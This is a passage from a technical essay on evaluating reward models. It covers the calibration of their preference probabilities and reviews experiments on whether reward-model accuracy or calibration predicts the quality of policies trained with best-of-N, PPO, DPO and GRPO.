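Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. If the pairs are left in that order, binning the predicted probability that the first answer wins gives misleading calibration results, because the first answer wins in every pair.

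Suppose the first answer won in all 100 pairs. Model A gives the first answer a 75 percent chance of winning on the 75 pairs that it gets right and a 25 percent chance on the 25 pairs that it gets wrong. The observed frequency is 100 percent in both bins, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

Adding each pair a second time with the answers swapped removes the problem. The 75 percent bin now holds the 75 pairs that the model got right and swapped copies of the 25 it got wrong, so the first answer won in 75 of the 100 cases. In the 25 percent bin, the first answer won in 25 of the 100 cases. The win rate in each bin matches the predicted probability, so the ECE is zero.

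*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that attach error bars to their scores, evaluates every pair in both orders. Its diagrams are symmetric around the midpoint because the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 100 percent. An overconfident model's curve is too flat, and an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped. Binning the confidence in the higher-scoring answer, as the formulas above do, gives the same ECE without including each pair twice.

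### Repairing the scale after training

Overconfidence is easy to repair. Temperature scaling divides every margin by a constant T before the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on pairs the model didn't train on. For model B, this is T = 2, which cuts its margins to 1.1 and its confidence to 75 percent. The order of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy and best-of-N selection stay the same.

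Platt scaling replaces the margin Δ with aΔ + b, where a and b are fitted to data. If the margin is signed, b should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities for A over B and B over A would not add up to 100 percent. A researcher who instead uses the size of the margin to predict whether the model was right can use both a and b.

Rescaling can turn B into A but not into C, because B's margins are all equally large and so hold no information about which pairs are hard. A few hundred labeled pairs may be enough to correct a high ECE, so it can be a less serious fault than an inability to tell easy pairs from hard ones, which takes better training to fix.

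A single temperature also can't correct errors that run in opposite directions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain under two different weather patterns. It rains on 20 percent of the days with one pattern and 40 percent of the days with the other, so the forecasts look right on average but are wrong for both patterns. A reward model could likewise be 80 percent confident on both coding and chat pairs, but be right on 90 percent of the coding pairs and 70 percent of the chat pairs. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the model's ECE would be zero. Computing ECE separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the errors.

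### How well calibrated reward models are

Ordinary training pushes a reward model toward calibration. If a share p of people prefer answer A, the average loss on that comparison is lowest when the model gives A probability p. But a model that sees the same comparisons repeatedly can become overconfident. The loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so a model that has memorised the labels can increase its margins without getting better at new pairs.

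Bai and colleagues typically trained on their data for only one pass. They checked calibration by plotting accuracy against the score margin and comparing it with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, so they were right somewhat more often than their margins implied. The researchers concluded that the scores could be trusted as forecasts of human preference, at least on answers like those in the training data.

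Their own tests show why that condition matters. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was right 86 percent of the time, but it made three mistakes with high confidence. In each, the better answer was an admission of ignorance and the worse one was polished but misleading. One of the misleading answers gave the wrong number of electors in American presidential elections. Anthropic researchers had written it by hand, whereas all the answers in the training data came from language models. A reliability diagram drawn from ordinary test pairs could not have revealed this kind of mistake.

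Bai and colleagues also describe their models as less calibrated at higher scores. They found that accuracy drops on pairs of high-scoring answers, but that isn't enough to show miscalibration. The margins in such pairs are usually small, so even a calibrated model would have low confidence and be wrong more often. Evidence of miscalibration would be lower accuracy on high-scoring pairs than on low-scoring pairs with the same margin.

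Calibration also depends on which labels the model is tested against. Suppose people split 84 to 16 on every pair and the reward model always gives the popular answer a probability of 84 percent. The model is perfectly calibrated against single labels, but it looks nine points underconfident against the majority vote of three labelers, which favors the popular answer 93 percent of the time. On a benchmark with checked answers, the ideal confidence is 100 percent wherever the correct answer is clear, so a model calibrated to human votes may look underconfident there.

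Careless labels have a similar effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each label as either a careful choice or a coin flip. If 90 percent of people prefer an answer but labelers flip a coin on a fifth of the pairs, only 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 percent of the labels will favor it. A reward model that predicts 82 percent is calibrated to the labels but underconfident about what people want.

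These differences make the ECE figures published in 2026 hard to compare. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 real chatbot answers, using the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. A language model sorted these messages into levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the reward models learned to predict the level on a scale from 1 to 4.

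The researchers tested calibration on RM-Bench pairs whose answers matched in style. They fitted Platt scaling on half the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76 percent on the other half. An older reward model, ArmoRM, had an ECE of 8.81 percent. The 2.76 percent figure is very good, but it describes the scores after a correction fitted to the same benchmark. A developer who used the raw scores as Bradley-Terry margins might find quite different calibration. A margin on this scale can't exceed 3, so the uncorrected confidence can't exceed about 95 percent.

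Peng and colleagues also measured how well the margins separate easy pairs from hard ones, an ability model C has but A lacks. Accuracy was 87 percent on pairs with a margin above 0.2, which made up about half the set. Their two models scored 77.0 and 78.4 percent on the full set, which implies 67 to 70 percent on the other half. The reward model's large margins are therefore more reliable than its small ones, though the separation is much weaker than C's.

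*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that A's rating is higher when both ratings are drawn at random from these distributions. Equal ratings count for neither side, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to less than 100 percent. If the model assigned all of the probability to a rating of 7 for both answers, each would have a zero chance of winning. Half of the probability of a tie would have to be added to each answer's chance of winning before the output could serve as a calibrated forecast for the pair.

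To calculate ECE, the paper groups the ratings into bad, normal and good rather than using pairs, and compares the model's confidence with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. On RewardBench, the original 32-billion-parameter language model had an ECE of 26.72 percent. Training on preferences reduced it to 10.62 percent, and training with additional labels for bad, normal and good answers reduced it to 5.18 percent. This last improvement is unsurprising, since the test uses the same three categories. Although calibration improved by this measure, pairwise accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent.

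The models in *RewardUQ* had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 on RewardBench with all four methods of computing error bars. The researchers had first discarded any settings with an ECE above 0.05 on a validation set, so this result doesn't show how well calibrated a typical reward model is. But it suggests that models calibrated on one dataset stay reasonably well calibrated on a new benchmark. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave most pairs a probability near 50 percent and was slightly overconfident on the rest.

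The error bars in this comparison help explain a predicted probability of 50 percent, which ECE does not. People may be evenly split, or the model may have seen too few similar answers to judge. A wide error bar suggests the second. The paper checks the bars by measuring how far the observed frequencies fall outside them, and this error was below 0.01 for the two models it examined most closely. But a bar from 0 to 100 percent would have zero error on this test, just as a constant prediction of 50 percent has zero ECE.

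In the broadest comparison, Thies and colleagues computed the ECE of the reward models on the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard that were trained with Bradley-Terry. They converted each model's scores for the four answers to a question into probabilities that each answer was the best. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but not perfect, and it was weaker for mathematics and precise instructions than for safety and staying on topic. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because one small error can ruin an answer.

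Some of the correlation between accuracy and calibration follows from the test's design, because when one answer is known to be correct, a model that gives it nearly all the probability is both accurate and calibrated. Thies and colleagues leave to future work whether a low expected calibration error (ECE) also predicts a better policy after training.

They also prove that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger choices. In one of their examples, all six orderings of three items are equally likely. A model gives the orderings 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 a probability of one third each and splits the rest equally among the other four. Its probabilities are right for every pair, since each item beats each other item half the time. But it gives item 2 a 17 percent chance of being the best, when the true chance is 33 percent. A reward model with one score per answer can't produce this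 exact pattern, because three equal scores would make all six orderings equally likely, but a judge that ranks several answers together could.

### Other things that go by the same name

Papers on reward models also use "calibration" for several other properties, and a model can have one of these without the others. The word may also refer to a chatbot's confidence in its own answers, which is unrelated to reward models.

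Calibration often means that scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 chatbot answers to different prompts, measuring how often an answer that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't. Their model did much better than conventional reward models. But the comparison favored their model, because its training data and the test labels came from the same kind of user messages, sorted in much the same way.

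In InfAlign, a training method, calibrating a score means converting it to a rank among the answers that the starting policy would write to the same prompt. An answer that scores higher than 90 percent of them gets a new score of 0.9. This keeps the order of the answers but discards the original margins between their scores. A score of 0.9 does not predict that 90 percent of people would prefer the answer to any particular alternative.

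CHARM uses "calibration" to mean correcting a bias toward particular language models. Some reward models score one chatbot's answers higher than its standing with human voters justifies, and CHARM uses the voters' ratings to adjust for this. Unlike temperature scaling, such a correction can change which answer in a pair scores higher. Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to slightly favor the language model it was built from, or a close relative. Standard ECE can't isolate such a bias, because it pools all the answers regardless of which language model wrote them.

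Calibration can also mean matching the mix of preferences in a group. Thies and colleagues describe a method by Halpern and other researchers that trains a collection of reward models so that the share of models scoring an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60 percent of people prefer a concise answer and 40 percent a detailed one, about 60 percent of the models should score the concise one higher. A single calibrated model can also give 60 percent, but the collection represents the two tastes as separate scores.

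Malik and colleagues call a reward model "well-calibrated" if it scores equally good answers about equally. The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. The Ties score combines two requirements: the model must rate every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

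Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "violet" 2.2, and its highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.5. The model passes because the gap between the lowest correct answer and the wrong one, 1.7, is larger than the spread among the correct answers, 0.8. If "red" had scored 5.0, the spread would be 2.8 and the model would fail the second requirement, even though it still ranks every correct answer above the wrong one. Training with such a model would push the policy toward "red" over "violet" more strongly than toward "violet" over the wrong answer. Pairwise accuracy does not detect this fault because it only counts pairs in which one answer is better than the other.

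Scores on Ties often differ from scores on other tests. A Skywork reward model with four billion parameters scored 96.6 percent on staying on topic but 67.4 on Ties, while the best judge reached 90.6 on Ties. Training data made a large difference when Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same seven-billion-parameter language model on two preference datasets. The Ties scores were 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both. But a high Ties score doesn't imply a low ECE. Doubling every reward doubles both the gap and the spread, so a badly overconfident model can pass the Ties test as easily as a calibrated one.

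## Whether accuracy or calibration predicts the trained model

The most reliable way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy, but this takes a lot of time and compute. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, whereas testing an eight-billion-parameter reward model on *RewardBench 2* took about eight minutes. Developers can sensibly rely on the benchmark instead only if reward models that score well on it also produce better policies.

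Researchers check this by collecting several reward models, measuring each one, and using each to improve a policy under otherwise identical conditions. They then calculate the correlation between the measure and the quality of the results. A correlation of 1 means that the measure predicts the results perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help. A negative correlation means that higher-scoring reward models tend to produce worse policies. (Pearson correlations use the scores themselves, and Spearman correlations use only their order.)

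### Accuracy against calibration

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both measures in the same experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised a policy against every reward model, once by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

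They scored each copy by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of improvement = (gain in gold reward from optimising the copy) / (gain in gold reward from optimising the gold model itself)

If optimising the gold model raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimising a copy raises it by 1.5, the copy's share is 0.75.

Accuracy on RewardBench's answer pairs had a Spearman correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. To compare accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers built other test sets with five answers to each prompt, which make ten pairs per prompt:

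| Measure | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ECE, five answers per prompt | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Choosing among these reward models by ECE would have been little better than choosing at random, partly because ECE depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect best-of-N.

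The case against ECE rests on this one narrow experiment. The ten reward models differ only in how many labels the researchers flipped. Their training also penalised large scores, which may have lowered their confidence regardless of their quality. Frick and colleagues use a Brier score, but it measures forecasts of how whole chatbots rank against each other, so it doesn't test calibration on pairs of answers.

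Adding more answers per prompt helped accuracy only a little. For a fixed total number of answers, five per prompt usually predicted the results better than two per prompt across more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Wen and colleagues also simulated labelers who make mistakes and can judge only a limited number of pairs. Under that limit, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

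There is a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to work. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in the score is real. The equations that Wen and colleagues derive reduce to

real share of each point gained = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

The share of each point gained that is real improvement is 35 percent at 70 percent accuracy, 50 percent at 75 percent accuracy, and 90 percent at 90 percent accuracy. In the best-of-N results, however, some reward models fell far from this curve, and equally accurate ones showed quite different overoptimisation. Their errors were evidently not simple noise, even though random flips had helped to produce them.

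The gold reward is another weakness of the experiment. The gold model and its copies were trained from the same starting model on the same prompts, so they probably share mistakes that people would notice. Some of the gold models were also trained on data with some labels flipped, which makes them odd stand-ins for human judgement. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how accuracy compares with ECE than of how well either would predict human opinion of a policy.

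### Choosing among finished answers

Accuracy has done best at predicting the results of best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, which cover mathematics, code, general knowledge, following instructions and open-ended requests. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

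The correlation is so high partly because the researchers chose conditions in which differences between reward models would affect the results. They used an early version of Tulu 3 because stronger models got most of the 16 answers right, so it mattered less which answer a reward model picked. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality. Most of the tests, like most of the benchmark, have checkable answers, so the result is better evidence about finding correct answers than about finding the ones people like.

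Accuracy predicts results better when it is measured on the same kind of prompt as the final task. In the best-of-N experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while the correlations for accuracy on chat, code or safety were only 0.24 to 0.34. Malik and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on the mathematics part of their benchmark predicted results on mathematics and coding well. Accuracy on their factuality questions best predicted average results, perhaps because every task suffers when a reward model misses false statements.

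Accuracy predicts much less when users want different things. For *Personalized RewardBench*, researchers used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a language model with half a billion parameters. A larger language model then judged whether each chosen answer met the user's criteria. The correlation between accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 when the researchers trained the policy with PPO. These correlations rest on only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 about one time in four. The paper defends its rankings by noting that each reward model's accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs, but that doesn't increase the number of reward models compared.

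### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues also trained the early version of Tulu 3 with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests:

| Reward models | Number | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but poor at judging answers | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
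| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In the first row, an extra 19 points on the benchmark did not improve the policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5, and the lowest-scoring reward model in the group still produced a policy at 60.2. Accuracy mattered only among the poor reward models, the worst of which seriously harmed the policy.

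The plateau may be due more to the training data than to the reward models. Tulu scored 60.3 when its developers trained it directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, so there may have been little more to gain. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run. This is how a careful developer would choose a policy, but it hides any decline later in training.

The most surprising results came from the three reward models built from Llama, which had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and gave the best results in best-of-N but barely improved the policy in PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are fine-tuned from the same base model, so even a reward model closely related to the policy did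 badly. The researchers conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage, here the Tulu models.

That advice fits the data, but the data come from three reward models built from one other fine-tuned model, and from a single policy. The researchers did not identify what goes wrong. A developer should test for the problem, but it's too early to conclude that it occurs generally.

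For PPO, the correlation of 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found is also less reliable than it looks. They later varied the KL penalty with the same ten reward models. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, though the settings were supposedly the same as in the main experiment. It rose to 0.67 with a penalty of β = 0.05 and fell slightly to 0.63 at 0.1. Since the repeat differed from the original result by 0.13, small differences between correlations don't mean much. The stronger penalties also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy, even though the overall rank correlation was higher than without a penalty.

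How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the test pairs. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the pairs compared a top answer with a middling one. For best-of-N, pairs with a middling and a poor answer worked better. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO changing the policy more, so that the policy increasingly writes answers from the top of the range. An ordinary test set would then be a poor guide to PPO results, since reward models are usually less accurate on good answers, as Bai and colleagues found.

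Drawing the test answers from the policy itself had no consistent effect on the correlation. It raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64.

### What human voters preferred

Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then asked people to judge the trained policies. DPO takes a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy writes no new answers during training, so DPO is an offline method, whereas PPO is online.

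The training went as follows:

1. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all 128,000 answers.
3. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking, the same position for every reward model.
4. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.

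They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table compares each policy's Arena score with the reward model's accuracy on the earlier Arena votes in the PPE test set:

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene, 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
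| OffsetBias, 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *None (Llama before training)* | | 1178 |
| Skywork, 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork, 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron, 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The differences are small. The best and worst policies are 44 Arena points apart, which means that voters prefer the better one about 56 percent of the time, and each score has an error margin of about ten points. Four reward models left the policy slightly below its starting score, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with Nemotron, the largest reward model, ranked last.

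Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any of their other measures. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with those scores. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as human voters did, but it had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. Training uses scores for single answers, so a reward model that is right only on average across thousands of answers may still teach the policy very little.

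The correlation between the two columns of the table is about 0.71, but it falls to about 0.28 over the remaining seven reward models when the two Athene models, which are related, are excluded. Frick and several co-authors had helped to build the Athene models, but the votes were blind, so their involvement can't have swayed the voters.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category was a better predictor than its average accuracy. The researchers divided the test votes into categories such as coding, mathematics, hard prompts and easy prompts. When they judged each reward model by its lower category scores, the correlation reached 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. This is plausible for PPO, but a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs has much less opportunity to exploit weaknesses. It is also easy to find a somewhat better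 formula after the fact when there are only nine results to fit.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had picked reward models that were already near the top of that benchmark, where the remaining differences may reflect how closely the developers had tuned their models to it. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that doing well on RewardBench makes a reward model worse.

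### Whether a reward model can be too accurate

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They suggest that very accurate reward models cause the policy to overfit. If they are right, developers should stop improving their reward models at some point, even if further improvement would take no extra resources.

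The experiment used three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller language model, to answer factual questions. The researchers trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied their accuracy by stopping their training at different points. They then trained the policies with PPO, stopped each run when the policy had moved too far from its starting point, and scored the answers with three separate reward models.

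| Quality judged | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judging model |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

The judging models were hardly more accurate than the best reward models tested. A judge that is wrong on three pairs in ten can't reliably show that a reward model of the same quality trains worse policies than a weaker one. The reward models that the researchers call highly accurate also score only 69 to 77 percent, so the experiment doesn't cover the accuracy of today's best reward models.

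The claim also depends on which reward model trained the best-scoring policy, and chance alone would usually favor one of middling accuracy. Suppose ten reward models of different accuracy train equally good policies, and the measurements are noisy. Each has a one in ten chance of coming first, so eight times out of ten the winner will be neither the most nor the least accurate, and moderate accuracy will seem to have worked best.

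The results also don't consistently explain why moderate accuracy would help. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher but less variable scores for factuality, and lower but more variable scores for completeness. The reward models differed in more than accuracy, because those trained for longer may also give larger or more widely spread scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment for a more modest conclusion, that greater accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a stronger policy.

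There is good evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone. The nine matched reward models from Malik and colleagues differed greatly in accuracy but trained about equally good policies. Those results show a plateau, with no sign of a peak at moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one design of reward model. Their result is another reason not to rely on accuracy alone, but I would need much better evidence to prefer a less accurate reward model.

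### The same accuracy for different reasons

Two reward models can pick the same answers for different reasons, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. In tests by Frick and colleagues, a simple rule that favors longer answers matched human votes 59.8 percent of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models in their experiment. A policy trained on that rule would learn only to write longer answers. OffsetBias, a reward model whose developers tried to remove such biases, was slightly less accurate, at 59.1 percent, but produced the fourth-best policy.

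In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that explain their verdicts in writing and have almost equal accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B scored 74.7 percent and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1 percent, and their scores on two other benchmarks were also within a point of each other. The researchers used each judge to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

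The judges differed far more in their explanations than in their accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one but gives its bulleted list as the reason. To count such cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation contained the same main reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B for 40 percent.

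Lai and colleagues then compared two ways of training judges. One rewarded only correct verdicts, and the other rewarded a correct verdict only if the reasons were also right. The policy had an average score of 53.9 before training:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with the right reasons | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
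| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Across these six judges and RRM-32B, the policy's average had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with the share of pairs that had both the right verdict and the right reasons. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks.

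Most of the contrast comes from the one collapsed policy. Over the six judges in the table, the correlations are much closer, about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for verdicts with the right reasons. The new measure also depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges matched them, although the researchers did compare its decisions with people's. And a written explanation may not reflect what determined the verdict.

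The comparison between training methods is better evidence than the correlation. Judges of the same size, trained on the same pairs, differed by less than a point in accuracy on HelpSteer3, but those trained on reasons produced policies that scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher. Training the smaller judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but the policy got slightly worse. Each judge was used to train only one policy, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The measure also doesn't work for scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

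### Why the correlations disagree

The correlations between accuracy and results look contradictory when set side by side:

| Experiment | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Judge of the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Existing tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
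| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.71 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Online training | Existing tests | 0.37 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | PPO | A language model | 0.37 |

Much of the disagreement could be due to chance, because most of the experiments have few reward models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.71 over nine reward models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.37 over seven with one from about −0.5 to 0.9. Only the experiment with 113 reward models gives a narrow range, from about 0.82 to 0.91. Wen and colleagues have 90 combinations of gold model and copy, but these are far from independent because they come from the same ten reward models.

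The range of accuracies matters just as much. If all the reward models are about equally accurate, other differences between them determine which policy is best. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 over a wide range of reward models, and a researcher tests a group whose accuracies are a third as spread out. If nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.51. Lai and colleagues tested judges whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between 73 and 76 percent, so a low correlation was likely.

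In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the correlation between benchmark score and result depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is about 0.72 over all 17 runs and about −0.72 when the three poor reward models are left out. The benchmark identifies reward models that are too poor to use, but its ranking of the others is misleading here because the top scorers were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than Tulu.

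How the developer uses the reward model also matters. In best-of-N, the reward model chooses among answers from a policy that doesn't change, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. The DPO experiment was similar, since each reward model selected the highest-scoring of 16 answers before training began. In PPO, the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, and its later answers may be unlike any in the test. This may also be why InternLM2-7B, which comes from a different family than Llama, could train a good Llama policy with DPO, while reward models built from a model closely related to the policy did badly in the PPO runs. Frick and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to online training.

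None of these experiments combines online training with human judgement of the results. The one that used human votes trained its policy offline, and the others used reward models, language models or existing tests to judge the policy. The largest policies had eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading chatbots have.

For now, a developer can use accuracy to discard poor reward models, preferably measured on prompts and answers like those training will involve. She can also use it to choose among the rest for best-of-N, but for PPO she would do better to train a small policy with each of them. Malik and colleagues suggest copying the training recipe of the reward model at the top of a leaderboard and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of simply downloading the top model. At eight billion parameters, this training takes about 64 processor-hours for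 each pass through the data, compared with 768 for one of their PPO runs.

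## When the size of a reward score matters

ECE depends on the size of the score margins, but several common ways of using a reward model ignore that size or cancel it out. A badly overconfident reward model can then work as well as a calibrated one, which probably explains much of why ECE is only weakly linked to training results.

### Procedures that ignore the scale

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt, so applying any increasing function to the scores, such as cubing them, doesn't change which response it picks. The function can differ from prompt to prompt.

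A formula that Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use in *InfAlign* makes this explicit. Let u be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that score lower than a given answer. If no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies the answer's probability by

N × u^(N−1)

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90 percent of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and a middling answer becomes half as likely. The formula uses the scores only to rank the answers.

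Order was also all that mattered in the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, who chose the training pairs by rank.

GRPO uses more of the information in the scores, but it divides by their spread within each group. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that multiplying every score by the same positive number therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. In a group of two answers with different scores, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the order counts. In larger groups the relative gaps still matter:

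| Scores of four answers | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +1.43, +0.39, −0.65, −1.17 |
| 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | +1.43, +0.39, −0.65, −1.17 |
| 2.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | +1.71, −0.34, −0.62, −0.75 |

The answers have the same order in every row. But when the top score rises to 2.0, the second-best answer falls below the group average, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. A reward model that exaggerates some gaps more than others can therefore change which answers GRPO makes more likely, even though best-of-N would pick the same answer.

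In their basic forms, RLOO and PPO don't divide the scores by their spread, so doubling the scores doubles the advantages. Without a KL penalty, though, doubling every score doesn't change which policy has the highest average. Wen and colleagues compared ECE with results from best-of-N and from PPO without a KL penalty, so the overall scale of the scores had little chance to affect those results.

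### What a KL penalty does with the scale

With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters because training weighs the score against a penalty that doesn't grow with it. For a penalty coefficient of β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their scores. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, where the starting policy is the prior and e^(r/β) is the weight of the evidence from a reward of r.

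With β = 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4. Under Bradley-Terry, that margin means that 88 percent of people prefer A. If the starting policy wrote A and B equally often, the ideal policy would choose A over B 88 percent of the time, matching people's preferences. An overconfident reward model that doubles the margin to 4 would multiply the odds by 55 and raise A's share to 98 percent.

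| Margin | Penalty weight β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 55 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 |

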